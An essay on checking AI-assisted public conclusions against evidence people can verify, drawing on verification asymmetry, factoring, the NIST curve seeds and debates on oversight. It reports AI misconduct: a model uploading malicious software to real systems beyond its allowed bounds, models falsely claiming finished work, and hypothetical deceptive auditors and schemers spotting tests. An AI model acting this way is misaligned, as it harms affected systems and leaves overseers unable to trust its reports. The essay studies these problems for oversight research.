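# Anchoring AI-Assisted Public Conclusions in Evidence People Can Check

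## The circularity problem and the proposed answer

People increasingly use AI systems to work out what is true, including about AI systems themselves. Suppose a journalist obtains a million pages of records from AI developers (test logs, transcripts of models at work, messages between staff) and wants to know whether any model behaved deceptively. At two minutes a page, one person working full time would need more than sixteen years to read them. So the journalist gives the pages to an AI system, which reports a day later that it found no deception.

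When an AI system searches an archive for signs that another model was deceptive and reports none, its report is weaker evidence than it seems, because the system may be deceptive too. Developers train their models in broadly similar ways, so training that made one model deceptive may have done the same to the other. A deceptive system would report no deception, and so would an honest system that read a clean archive. The circularity problem is that people rely on AI systems to judge whether AI systems are trustworthy.

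Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the journalist starts at even odds that the archive contains deception, and that an honest system would find it 95% of the time. A report of "none found" then lowers the probability of deception from 50% to about 5%. Now suppose that, if the archive does contain deception, there is a 30% chance that the reading system is also deceptive and hides it. The same report then lowers the probability only to 25%. A more thorough system would barely help, because almost all the remaining doubt is about the system's honesty. Even if an honest system never missed anything, the probability would still be 23%.

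Researchers call an AI system misaligned when it does not pursue what the people directing it want. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* explains that the word concerns motives, not knowledge or morality. An aligned system may be too stupid to succeed at its task, or may faithfully serve a criminal. A misaligned one can be very capable and give correct answers nearly all the time. Transformer also describes the worry that misalignment will spread between models, as those that help build their successors pass on their blind spots.

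Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has faced this problem itself. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the test report released with the model, says that staff used the model to debug its own evaluation software, analyse the results and fix faults under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model in that position could influence the measurement of its own abilities. It judged the risk insignificant because it considered its usual training unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals and had found no evidence of any. That finding relied partly on the evaluations the model had helped with, though outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had also examined the model.

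*AI for AI for Epistemics*, by the research organisation Forethought, describes what this could grow into once AI systems do most of the work of building the tools that people use to find out what is true. Developers need some signal of quality to make such a tool very good. Forecasts can be checked against events, but conceptual arguments provide hardly any such signal, and people are poor at judging in the moment whether an argument clarifies an issue or is merely satisfying. Optimising hard against a poor signal may produce a powerful tool that steers people away from the truth without their noticing, which Forethought calls epistemic misalignment. This can happen even if the system does not seek power. Forethought adds that a misaligned system that did seek power could mislead people in order to disempower them "whenever we are unable to check their answers".

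Forethought pairs this with trust lock-in, in which people adopt tools they trust and then trust them more because they are widely used. If the first tool to gain wide trust doesn't deserve it, because someone built it to push an agenda or because it was early but mediocre, it may keep its place by recommending itself and disparaging its rivals. People who ask the tool whether to trust it are in the same position as the journalist.

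### Asking a second AI system

The natural remedy is a second opinion from a different AI system, but this helps only to the extent that the two systems' errors are independent, and the evidence on that is discouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Models from the same developer did so more often, and so, less predictably, did more accurate models. Using a more accurate system for the second opinion may therefore make the check less independent.

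*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors weaken a majority vote. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. Disagreement among models is therefore a useful warning for someone without the answer key, but their agreement is only weak evidence that an answer is correct.

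Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. The contrast is probably overstated, because a surprising event makes any two sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction, and the human range comes from earlier research on different questions.

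Models that judge text are also biased toward their own writing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, traces this bias to perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. A model writes text that is predictable to it and rates such text higher when judging. A panel of judges reduces this bias only if its members really differ from the writer. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, likens a model judging its own writing to a fifth-grader grading their own essays.

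These findings are about error and bias. None of the studies tested whether two models would conceal the same thing, and shared mistakes about Colombian law are weak evidence that they would. Still, a journalist who uses a second system to check the first needs some reason to think the second doesn't have the same fault. If that reason comes from a third system, the journalist needs a reason to trust that one too.

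*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that when a model's judgment justifies other judgments of the same nature, the justification is circular by construction, and that neither a better model nor better calibration can fix this. As a general rule, this seems too strong. People can test an AI judge on questions whose answers they already know, just as they can test a thermometer in boiling water, so its record rests on something outside the circle. The journalist still has a narrower problem, because a deceptive system could do well on every question with a known answer and deceive only on the others.

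### Evidence a person can check

Under the proposed answer, the journalist accepts the reading system's conclusion only as far as it rests on human-checkable evidence, meaning evidence whose bearing on a claim a person can test without taking an AI system's word for it. The reading system may still find all the evidence. If it points to page 612,408, and that page shows a model lying about its test results, the system's own honesty matters much less.

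Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) contains an early form of the idea, in which people would grow more sceptical of unsupported AI statements but still believe those argued in separate steps, once humans had checked a sample of the steps. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) want AI agents to supply an audit trail for their conclusions and to state claims in a form that lets others prove them wrong.

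Three kinds of evidence fit the description. One is a primary document, which is the original record of a fact, such as a law, dataset, filing or log. If an AI system generates the claim that a city fines drivers 80 euros for parking on the pavement, a resident can open the bylaw, find the clause, and check the surrounding clauses for exceptions. The resident should get the bylaw from the city's website rather than rely on a copy the system supplies.

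A reproducible computation comes with its data and method, so anyone can run it again. For example, suppose a borrower is told that a loan of 200,000 euros at 4% interest over 25 years costs 1,056 euros a month. The borrower can check this in a minute by entering the amount, rate and term into a spreadsheet's loan formula. Checking a statistical claim works the same way but takes more: the dataset, the code and perhaps a day's work.

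A certificate is a short object that proves a claim if it passes a simple test. For example, a completed sudoku proves that the puzzle has a solution. Anyone who doubts this can check that every row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9 and that the printed digits are still in place, regardless of who filled in the grid or how. The factors of a number are also a certificate. Finding the factors of 8,051 by trial means dividing by 2, 3, 5 and so on through the primes until the twenty-third, 83, divides it evenly. Checking the answer only requires multiplying 83 by 97. This gap in effort between finding an answer and checking it is called the verification asymmetry, and for factoring it becomes enormous as the numbers get longer. Formal proofs are similar, since a computer program can check them line by line.

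### What a checker has to ask

A person checking a piece of evidence faces four separate questions: whether it is genuine, whether it contains what the claim attributes to it, whether it was fairly selected from the evidence that exists, and whether the conclusion follows.

A case from 2026 shows how the answers can differ. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during security exercises. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to it. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed the repository was part of the simulation,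 and has since published the transcript.

Readers mostly depend on Anthropic, the company whose model is at issue, to know whether the transcript is genuine. PyPI could provide a partial outside check, since its security systems removed the package and it should have records of that. Judging whether evidence is genuine is likely to get harder in general. Forethought expects that people may struggle to tell real evidence from fake as AI-generated text, images and video improve. Readers can more easily check whether the transcript contains what Anthropic attributed to it, because anyone can look for the passages in which the model wrote that it was in a simulation.

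Selection is a separate concern because the transcript covers only one of the seven runs in the incidents now known. In July, Anthropic withheld the others to protect the affected organisations. That is a respectable reason, but readers still see only the run Anthropic chose. Evidence is filtered when someone presents true items but leaves out others that would change the conclusion, and the items shown may give no hint of the omission.

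Anthropic's account failed on the last question. In September Anthropic conceded that it had been too confident about the model's beliefs, since its only evidence for them was the model's own statements. The July quotations were genuine and accurate, but the inference from them to the model's beliefs was weak. Anthropic's researchers had re-run the model from points in the transcript, with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, and the model's actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. They now attribute its stated belief to biased reasoning.

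Some kinds of evidence leave more of these questions open than others. A solved sudoku leaves practically none open. Rerunning a computation shows whether the number follows from the data, but not whether the data are genuine or well chosen. Most of the journalist's evidence consists of documents, which leave all four questions open.

### Finding one and finding none

The journalist's question has two possible answers, and they need different evidence. "Yes, a model behaved deceptively" is an existential claim, a claim that something exists or happened, so one genuine example proves it. "No model did" is a universal claim, a claim that something holds in every case or never happens, so no single example can prove it. An AI system that answers yes can hand over the page containing its example, but a system that answers no has no such page. The proposal therefore protects the journalist fairly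 well against a false accusation but badly against a false all-clear, which is the answer a deceptive system would give.

Anthropic's count of its own incidents ran into this difficulty. The July review covered 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents. It relied on a search by an AI agent, which, according to Anthropic, missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff identified these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth incident in them. That incident dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so the record already existed when that model's system card came out in February.

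Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. A person can check each of the four by reading its transcripts from beginning to end. The claim that there are no others as severe depends on the rules of the first scan and on Claude's review of its own transcripts. It may well be true, and the search's recovery of all four known incidents supports it, but no one outside Anthropic could confirm it by looking at a document.

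People can verify some universal claims. A mathematical proof can establish one, and the journalist could read the whole archive if it were forty pages long. The problem arises when a claim covers every page of an archive too long for people to read.

### When the conclusion is public

Unlike the borrower who checks a loan payment, the journalist's readers rely on a result they have not checked themselves. A conclusion is public when many people rely on it but few of them have the access, time and expertise to check it.

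Marchal and colleagues observe that no one has the time or capacity to master every subject, so everyone depends on the testimony of scientists, journalists and other experts. They think AI agents may produce information faster than individuals can verify it, and may make many sources appear to agree independently when they do not. The result could be a "verification crisis", in which people no longer know how to settle competing claims.

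Few people check the evidence for a public conclusion, so its value to everyone else depends on whether they have reason to believe those who do. The 2024 essay from Forethought suggests that institutions with different political affiliations should each verify claims about how trustworthy an AI method is, so that as many people as possible have a checker they trust. A reader who has opened none of the journalist's documents still learns something if the developers' critics and the developers' lawyers have both read them and agree on what they contain. Publishing the documents gives no such assurance if each reader merely assumes that somebody has checked them.

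People who accept the proposal's aim disagree about how far it can go. Some think it works because checking is so much easier than finding that people can verify the important conclusions by tracing each claim back to its original evidence. Others think checking is often no easier than finding, because judging whether a selection is fair or an inference is sound may take as much knowledge of the archive as the search itself. A third group thinks AI systems must share the checking, since people could never get through it alone, and that people should check enough of the AI systems' work to keep it honest.

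## The case for relying on checkable evidence

The argument for the proposal has four premises:

1. Finding an answer is often expensive, while checking one that somebody has found is often cheap.
2. A check that succeeds supports the claim whatever the finder's motives.
3. One person's check can serve everyone who relies on the conclusion.
4. People publish fewer falsehoods when they expect others to expose them.

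Together, these would let the public use AI systems that it has no reason to trust. The systems would do the hard work of searching, a few people would do the easier work of checking, and everyone else would rely on those people. Invented evidence would fail the check, so nobody would need to decide beforehand whether the system was honest.

### Who defends which premise

Few people defend all four premises, and some who defend one have little interest in the others. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei writes about the gap between finding and checking answers because it matters for training AI. One of his examples is BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers may take hundreds of websites to find but far fewer to confirm.

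Wei doesn't think checking an answer is always easier than producing one. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can recommend a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, though it would take years to learn whether it does people any good. He adds that work done in advance can make checking easier, as an answer key does for a maths contest. Numbered pages and a search index could likewise let an archive's readers find a quoted passage in seconds.

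Jason Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. If so, AI systems will be strongest where people can best check them, which favors relying on checkable evidence. But if developers train a system hard to pass a check that only roughly tracks the truth, the system may learn to pass it with wrong answers.

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, argues more broadly that, in his experience, verification is much easier than generation in virtually every field of research and development. He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that people could not verify an AI system's contributions to alignment research. Christiano says that a mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to produce one, and that testing a graphics chip is far easier than building it. Some of his examples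 come with conditions, such as that judging a machine-learning paper may take an independent replication or a look at the code. He gives no measurements, and John Wentworth disputes his claim, arguing that outsiders often don't know which questions to ask.

Christiano grants that someone could deliberately build hardware that only seems useful, but thinks this would be much harder than building useful hardware. He also thinks that recognising a good argument against the fake would be easier than making the fake, though this helps only if somebody supplies the argument.

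The premises about shared checks and deterrence come mostly from Forethought. Its *Design Sketches* (2025) estimates that an AI system could examine a social media post and write a note on it for roughly one to ten cents. That may be too much for each reader to pay separately, but it is trivial for a post with thousands of readers. Human work can be shared in the same way. If a fact-checker spends two hours on a claim and 10,000 people rely on the result, the check takes less than a second of work per person.

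Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from deterrence. Lying often benefits the liar when it is unremarkable, but honesty is generally the best policy once people dig into suspicious claims. Checkers wouldn't have to catch every lie. If a company would lose nine times as much from exposure as it would gain from an undetected falsehood, lying would hurt it on average once the chance of exposure passed one in ten. This reasoning fits companies and politicians better than AI systems, since a misaligned system may not care about its reputation, or may need to deceive people only once. Forethought presents the shift toward honesty as a possibility and has no measurements of it.

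### Factoring and the class NP

Computer science has an exact version of the gap between finding an answer and checking it. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means the checking time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length, such as its square or cube. For example, "Does this sudoku have a solution?" is in NP because a completed grid serves as the certificate. Nearly all computer scientists think some NP problems can't be solved quickly, which would mean that the gap between solving and checking them keeps widening as the problems get longer.

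For a problem in NP, a short certificate is guaranteed to exist only when the answer is "yes". No one knows of a type of short certificate that could prove, for every very large sudoku without a solution, that no solution exists. Similarly, the journalist's AI system can't point to a page that proves "no deception". The definition of NP also requires an exact test, fixed in advance. There is no such test for whether a summary is fair, so we can't use NP to judge how hard fairness is to check.

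The gap between the work of factoring a number and the work of checking the factors grows with the number's size. Factoring 8,051 took 23 trial divisions, but factoring the seven-digit number 1,022,117 takes 169, because the first 168 primes all fail before 1,009 divides it exactly, giving 1,013. Checking the answer still takes one multiplication: 1,009 × 1,013 = 1,009,000 + 13,117 = 1,022,117. Every two digits added to a number like this multiply the trial divisions by almost ten but make the multiplication only slightly longer.

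Someone could also find the factors in a minute by noticing that the number equals 1,011² − 2², which is (1,011 − 2) × (1,011 + 2). The person checking them doesn't need to know which method the finder used.

RSA-896 is a 270-digit number from a public list of factoring challenges. Its factors were unknown until September 19, 2026, when Stephen Weis of Anthropic found them with Claude's help. Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors, and the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*). That is equivalent to some 1,100 processors working at once. It was the second record in 16 days (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). The previous record was a 260-digit number factored by Eric Lu, which Cook reported on September 3 (2026, *New RSA number factored*).

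*RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) is a web page that contains little more than the number RSA-896 and its two 135-digit factors. A computer can multiply the factors in a tiny fraction of a second. Doing this by hand takes 18,225 single-digit multiplications and a lot of adding, but a reader can partly check the result right away. The factors end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391, so the full product must end in 391, as RSA-896 does.

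A careful checker would copy the challenge number from another source, since anyone can multiply two primes and present the result as a hard number they have factored. Multiplying the factors then shows whether the factorization is correct. It doesn't test the ten days, the 30 GPU-years or how much Claude contributed, so readers depend on Weis for those.

### The origin of the NIST seeds

Anyone can check a factorization by multiplying the factors. Most answers to questions about the past have no comparable test, but in October 2026 a Claude model answered a question about what someone at the US National Security Agency (NSA) did in 1997 and provided a certificate for checking the answer.

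The question concerned elliptic curves, which underlie much of the encryption on the web. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) gives their form as y² = x³ − 3x + b, with arithmetic modulo a large prime. Nearly every value of b seems to be secure, but someone who secretly knew of a class of weak curves could build in a backdoor by picking b from that class.

To guard against this, the standard derived b by putting a starting number, called a seed, through a hash function, which makes it infeasible to work backward from a chosen b to a seed. A designer could still have tried many seeds and kept one that gave a weak curve. The US standards institute NIST published the curves in 2000 with seeds that the NSA had supplied without explanation. Cook notes that it was reasonable to suspect the NSA of doing this, because it did put a backdoor in a different standard, the random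 number generator Dual_EC_DRBG.

Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee responsible for the seeds, recalled hashing a humorous English message but couldn't remember its wording. He died in early 2023. That October the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, offered a reward for recovering the inputs behind five of the seeds. He warned that even recovering the original sentence would not be a complete guarantee. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (2023) explained that Solinas could have hashed many sentences and kept whichever gave the NSA what it wanted.

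Earlier searchers, including some at Anthropic, had failed to find the sentence. *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee then gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the sentence theory, and that the model solved it in under 30 minutes.

Owen (2026) summarises the search in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*. Claude guessed that the seeds came from a random number generator of the kind supplied with 1990s programming software, and wrote a program to look for traces of one. It found a trace in four of the five seeds for a family of related curves. When those four seeds are split into 32-bit pieces, every piece starts with a zero, as it would if it came from a common generator whose outputs are 31 bits long. A random seed has a 1 in 32 chance of showing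 this pattern. Anyone can see the pattern in the list that Valsorda published in 2023.

The seeds that mattered most kept fewer bits of each output, so Claude used a standard method, lattice reduction, to reconstruct the generator's hidden state. Each step of the generator multiplies the state by a constant, adds another constant and keeps the last 48 bits. That step is reversible, so Claude ran the generator backwards until it reached a state with the distinctive form of a newly started generator. The starting numbers were clock readings, in seconds since the start of 1970, from between May 1997 and April 1998.

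Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) published the clock readings, the position of each seed in the generator's output and short code for rerunning the generator. For P-256, the most widely used of the curves, the evidence is two numbers: the clock reading 871,696,354 (01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997) and the position 1,842. A checker starts the generator with the clock reading and draws candidate seeds of 20 bytes each. The 1,842nd is the seed that NIST published.

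In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes writing his own version of the procedure in another programming language and getting all five seeds. He had personally guaranteed the reward, so he had good reason to be careful. The reward came to $36,864 because the winners gave it to charity.

His rerun practically rules out coincidence. Two years contain about 63 million seconds. If each second starts a run of 8,000 candidates, there are roughly 500 billion candidates, against about 10⁴⁸ possible seeds. The chance that any candidate would match a given seed by accident is below one in 10³⁶, and the procedure matches five seeds. We can therefore conclude that the seeds came from this generator without relying on the honesty of Claude or Anthropic. But nobody outside Anthropic can verify the half-hour or the absence of hints by recomputation.

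### From the seeds to the backdoor

People cared about the seeds because of a possible backdoor. The rerun establishes where the seeds came from, but ruling out a backdoor takes a further inference. Someone could have tried many clock readings, or typed in a number that was never on the clock, and kept one that led to a weak curve.

Valsorda answers this by counting the available choices. If the NSA could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 usable candidates that followed, it would have had about a billion combinations, or barely 30 bits of freedom. The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to plant a weakness using 70 bits of freedom, about a trillion times as many choices. Valsorda concludes that the discovery completely rules out their technique.

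With a billion choices, the NSA could still have expected to find a weak curve if at least one curve in a billion had a weakness that only the agency knew about. Valsorda had earlier endorsed an argument by the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes that outside researchers would have noticed such a large class of weak curves in 25 years of looking. That is a sensible judgement about what mathematicians would have discovered, but no computation confirms it.

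The procedure also produces about twice as many usable seeds as the standards contain. For P-256, whoever ran the program skipped the 876th candidate, even though it would have worked. Valsorda suspects an innocent cause, such as a bug, but found no explanation that fits. Because there were so few usable seeds to skip, the discrepancy gives little support to the backdoor theory.

Cook somewhat overstates the findings in writing that Anthropic's researchers showed the curves "were not seeded with a backdoor". According to Owen, Anthropic says only that the findings make a deliberate backdoor much less plausible. The clock readings are still better evidence than the lost sentence would have been, because there are far more English sentences to try than seconds in two years.

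### The proposal as a specification

The trail from the claim about the seeds to its evidence was unusually short. Forethought has sketched a system called provenance tracing that would lay out such a trail for any public claim. Suppose a news article says that the NIST curves have no backdoor because their seeds came from a clock.

The system would first split the sentence into claims and tag each as fact or opinion, and as original or repeated. Here it would separate the claim about the seeds' origin from the claim that there is no backdoor. It would then follow the citations from the article to Anthropic's post, and from there to the code and the NIST standard. If a citation was missing, it would estimate the likely source. It would score each source's reliability, looking for groups that cite one another in circles and for conflicts of interest, such as Anthropic's interest in its own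 model's success. A public database would store the results and let people endorse or dispute each link. Readers would see all this by tapping the claim.

Forethought suggests that people could place little trust in AI output without sources. Developers would then have a reason to build systems that show their evidence. This rule is easy to apply, but a system can satisfy it by attaching citations that don't support its claims.

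AI systems would do most of the splitting, tracing and scoring, and Forethought warns that errors could accumulate when models work on the output of other models. Accepting the reliability score therefore means trusting an AI system, but readers can instead follow the links to the code and rerun it themselves.

Staff of the Future of Life Foundation, writing in a personal capacity, have proposed something similar called a "full epistemic stack". Its lower layers would record observations and who made them, then link claims to their evidence and to objections against them. Judgements of trust would come only in the top layer, because people differ about whom they trust. The proposers expect most people won't bother to trace claims. They think honesty would improve anyway if everyone knew that claims could be traced and that AI assistants would trace them, though this would leave much of the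 checking to AI systems.

### Measuring whether a report is checkable

Neither design includes a test of whether a particular report is checkable enough. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) propose such a test for AI research agents, the Auditable Autonomous Research standard. Its basic rule is that verifying a report must take far less effort than producing it. Reviewers may use only the report, the sources it cites and a map that links each claim to its evidence through the reasoning. If they have to repeat the experiments or piece the reasoning together from activity logs, the agent fails.

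An error by an agent called The AI Scientist shows why the rule is useful. Asked to reduce the computation needed to train neural networks, the agent reported an improvement in efficiency, although its own experiment had used 23% more computation. The evaluators who caught this spent hours reading code and logs, an effort that Rasheed and colleagues compare to doing the research by hand. A link from the claim to the measured computation would have let them find the error in about a minute.

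Rasheed and colleagues illustrate three of the standard's four measures with an invented example. In it, two agents use the same four sources to make three claims about whether looking up documents improves a model's accuracy. One agent shows its reasoning and scores 1 on all three measures, while the other hides its reasoning.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Score of the agent that hides its reasoning |
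|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path back to sources, divided by all claims | 0.33 |
| Provenance soundness | Citations whose source supports the claim, divided by all citations | 0.25 |
| Contradiction transparency | Conflicts between sources that the report discloses, divided by all such conflicts | 0 |
| Audit effort | Average minutes an expert needs to verify a claim, over a sample of claims | Not given |

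A report that cites a real paper in every sentence may have full coverage but zero soundness if none of the papers supports the sentence citing it. Measuring soundness requires judging how strongly each source supports each claim. In the example, a language model does this, and a person could check its judgements by reading the passages.

Contradiction transparency has a more serious gap, because it counts only conflicts among the sources the agent retrieved. An agent that never retrieves the one paper disagreeing with its conclusion can get a perfect score. The averages also give every claim the same weight. A report with 40 sound citations out of 41 scores 0.98, even if the one bad citation is for a claim the conclusion depends on.

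Audit effort is the measure that tests the verification asymmetry directly, but measuring it requires timing people as they check claims. Rasheed and colleagues suggest an easier substitute: counting the sources and reasoning steps behind each claim. This count could mislead, because one hard step may take an expert longer than ten easy ones.

### Conditions the argument needs

The argument is strongest when a claim comes with a short certificate, meaning a small piece of evidence that a checker can test directly. RSA-896 has two factors, and each NIST seed has a clock reading and a position, so a checker can start immediately and knows when the check is finished. The claim that The AI Scientist had improved efficiency came with no certificate, and checking it took hours.

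The evidence must also be genuine. NIST published the seeds in 2000, and copies have been widely used since, so neither Claude nor Anthropic could have altered them to fit the answer. A developer could alter a log that exists only on its own computers, however easy the log is to read.

Fair selection also matters, and the seeds were a lucky case because anyone who reruns the generator gets every candidate in order, including the usable ones that the standards left out. Rerunning it therefore reveals the awkward facts as well as the convenient ones, which may not happen when an AI system picks pages from an archive.

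Finally, the AI system must not control the tools that people use to check it. If a system supplies both an answer and the program that tests it, the program may print "correct" even if the answer is wrong. A few lines of code that just printed the five NIST seeds would produce the same output as code that generated them from the clock. People can guard against this by reading the code, if it is short, or by writing a new program from the description, as Valsorda did.

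## The case that checking is often as hard as finding

The factors of RSA-896 and the clock readings behind the NIST seeds could each be checked quickly. The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks examples like these mislead people into believing that checking is generally easier than finding. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he traces this belief to NP, which contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Even if finding solutions to NP problems is much harder than checking them, that doesn't show how many of the questions people care about are easy to check.

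### Programs that stop and programs that never do

Wentworth argues that checking can be harder than finding, using the example of computer programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop. It is easy to write one, such as a program that prints "hello" and stops. But there is no general method for determining whether any given program halts.

Suppose a program goes through the even numbers from 4 upward and stops at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. It passes 4 (2 + 2), 6 (3 + 3) and 8 (3 + 5). A student could write this program in ten minutes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that the program never stops, and mathematicians still have not proved or disproved it.

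If the program did stop, the number it stopped at would be a certificate, because anyone could confirm that no two primes add up to it. If it runs forever, no amount of running it will prove that. Computer Things, a newsletter about software, similarly notes that someone who says a program halts can state the number of steps it takes, and a checker can run it for that many steps. A patient checker can therefore confirm the existential claim that a program halts, but has no such test for the universal claim that it never halts.

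Checking is therefore hard in Wentworth's example because the checker must be able to judge any program, with no explanation from its author. When the author supplies a statement about the program, checking is again easier than finding. In *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato conclude from a formal model that finding true statements about programs is harder than checking statements already supplied.

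One of Wentworth's commenters suggested a neater example. Multiplying two primes is quick, but confirming that someone else's number is the product of exactly two primes means factoring it. Making 1,022,117 from 1,009 and 1,013 takes one multiplication, while a checker who gets only the number needs 169 trial divisions. If the maker also hands over the factors, the checker needs 22 divisions to show that both are prime and one multiplication to confirm the product. The work needed for a check depends on what the finder can hand over, and for some true conclusions that is very little.

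### Asking for a clearer answer

Another commenter replied to Wentworth with the example of a pile of sand that must be more than six inches tall. Anyone can make one by piling the sand twelve inches high, but judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches takes fine instruments and a definition of "tall". The person who ordered the pile can avoid needing either by asking for a taller one. Similarly, someone who wants a program that halts can reject any program they can't follow.

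This is a good answer when many different things would satisfy the person asking, but it helps less when the question is about one particular thing. The journalist with a million pages can reject an unclear report, but can't swap the archive for one that is easier to judge. If the true answer is "no deception", clear evidence for it may not exist, in which case a journalist who insists on it will avoid error but never get an answer.

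Wentworth replied that asking again fails against an adversary, who searches for cases that fool the checker. Such a case looks clear, so the checker sees no reason to send it back. He added that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. He argued that if missing an error carried a death sentence, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. The commenter answered that hardly anyone would then feel competent to write papers either, and that people can delegate work to AI systems if they have a meaningful chance of catching fraud.

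A meaningful chance of catching a cheat is more useful when the cheat has to succeed many times. If checkers have a 20% chance of catching each fraud, they have an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten frauds, but someone who needs to deceive them only once will get away with it 80% of the time. The commenter's standard therefore suits a contractor who sends in work every week better than a model whose developer is about to put it in charge of something important.

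The commenter also argued that people can divide the work. It is very hard to tell whether code has a security hole, but usually easy to confirm a real one once someone points to it. He challenged Wentworth to show a hole that remains hard to confirm. He also said that he had looked at entries in a contest for hiding malicious behavior in innocent-looking code, and that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once shown them. Software is a favorable case because a sceptic can demand a demonstration of the attack, though an attack that needs years of computing is harder to demonstrate.

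A third participant asked what this achieves, since people want to know that the code has no holes left. Each real hole an AI system reports is useful to them, but once it stops reporting any, they are back to a "none found" that they can't check. This objection seems right to me, but it only limits the commenter's argument and doesn't refute the rest of it.

### Errors that survive review

Checkers can face something like Wentworth's adversary even if no AI system means to deceive them. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, point out that training a system on human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they miss. They focus on AI systems that do AI safety research, but the mechanism is general.

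Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a system's reports contain 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 81 of the obvious errors and one of the subtle ones, or 82% of the total. Training then removes nine-tenths of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones. If reviewers catch each kind at the same rate as before, they now catch about 9 of the remaining 19 errors, or 48%. Fewer errors get past review (about 10 instead of 18), but reviewers who still believe they catch four errors in five are wrong. Further training could also make the subtle errors more common or harder to see.

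Reviewers may also look for the wrong mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that builds a test for scheming (pursuing a hidden goal) and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py". The model under test could read the file name and behave well. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not think to check for it.

### Faults the buyer cannot see

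People can check only for problems they think to look for. Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) illustrates this with household items such as his keyboard, carpet and refrigerator. He expects that if he researched any one of them thoroughly, he would usually find faults that make his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. He bought them without knowing what to look for, and manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice.

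He and Christiano have argued about the single-hose portable air conditioner. It blows air from the room out of the window, so warm air leaks in from elsewhere to replace it. A buyer standing in the cold draught may never realise this.

A commenter reported the opposite experience: learning more about popular products mostly revealed clever features. Neither side has measurements, and Wentworth says testing his view would take deep research into many products. The commenter also observed that shoppers have little time and only need a purchase to be worthwhile. That standard is fair for refrigerators, but an unnoticed fault may be unacceptable in a claim that an AI system is safe.

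Outsourced software is closer to the case of AI. Suppose a contractor delivers a large piece of code for an app. The customer can run it and see that it works in the cases they try, but Wentworth doubts that they can tell whether it does what they want in other cases or is free of security holes. Formal verification tools can prove that code meets a precise specification, but writing the specification may take as much work as writing the code, and customers often don't know what they want precisely enough to write one.

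A reader of an AI-written report is in much the same position as this customer. They may confirm that every quotation is accurate but not know that a specialist would have asked for the results of a different experiment.

### Why a claim of safety is a universal claim

It can be easy to prove that a model lied in a particular case. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 impossible programming tasks, and the model falsely reported finishing them in 29% of samples. Nobody had to judge the quality of the work, because any report of success had to be false. One genuine transcript would prove that the model had done this at least once.

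The claim "This model does not deceive people" covers every conversation the model has had or will have. Philosophy Now's *Corvid Captured* gives a similar example. To confirm that all crows are black, someone would have to examine every crow, or at least a large and properly random sample. A random sample of transcripts can show that a model rarely deceives people in the situations the sample covers.

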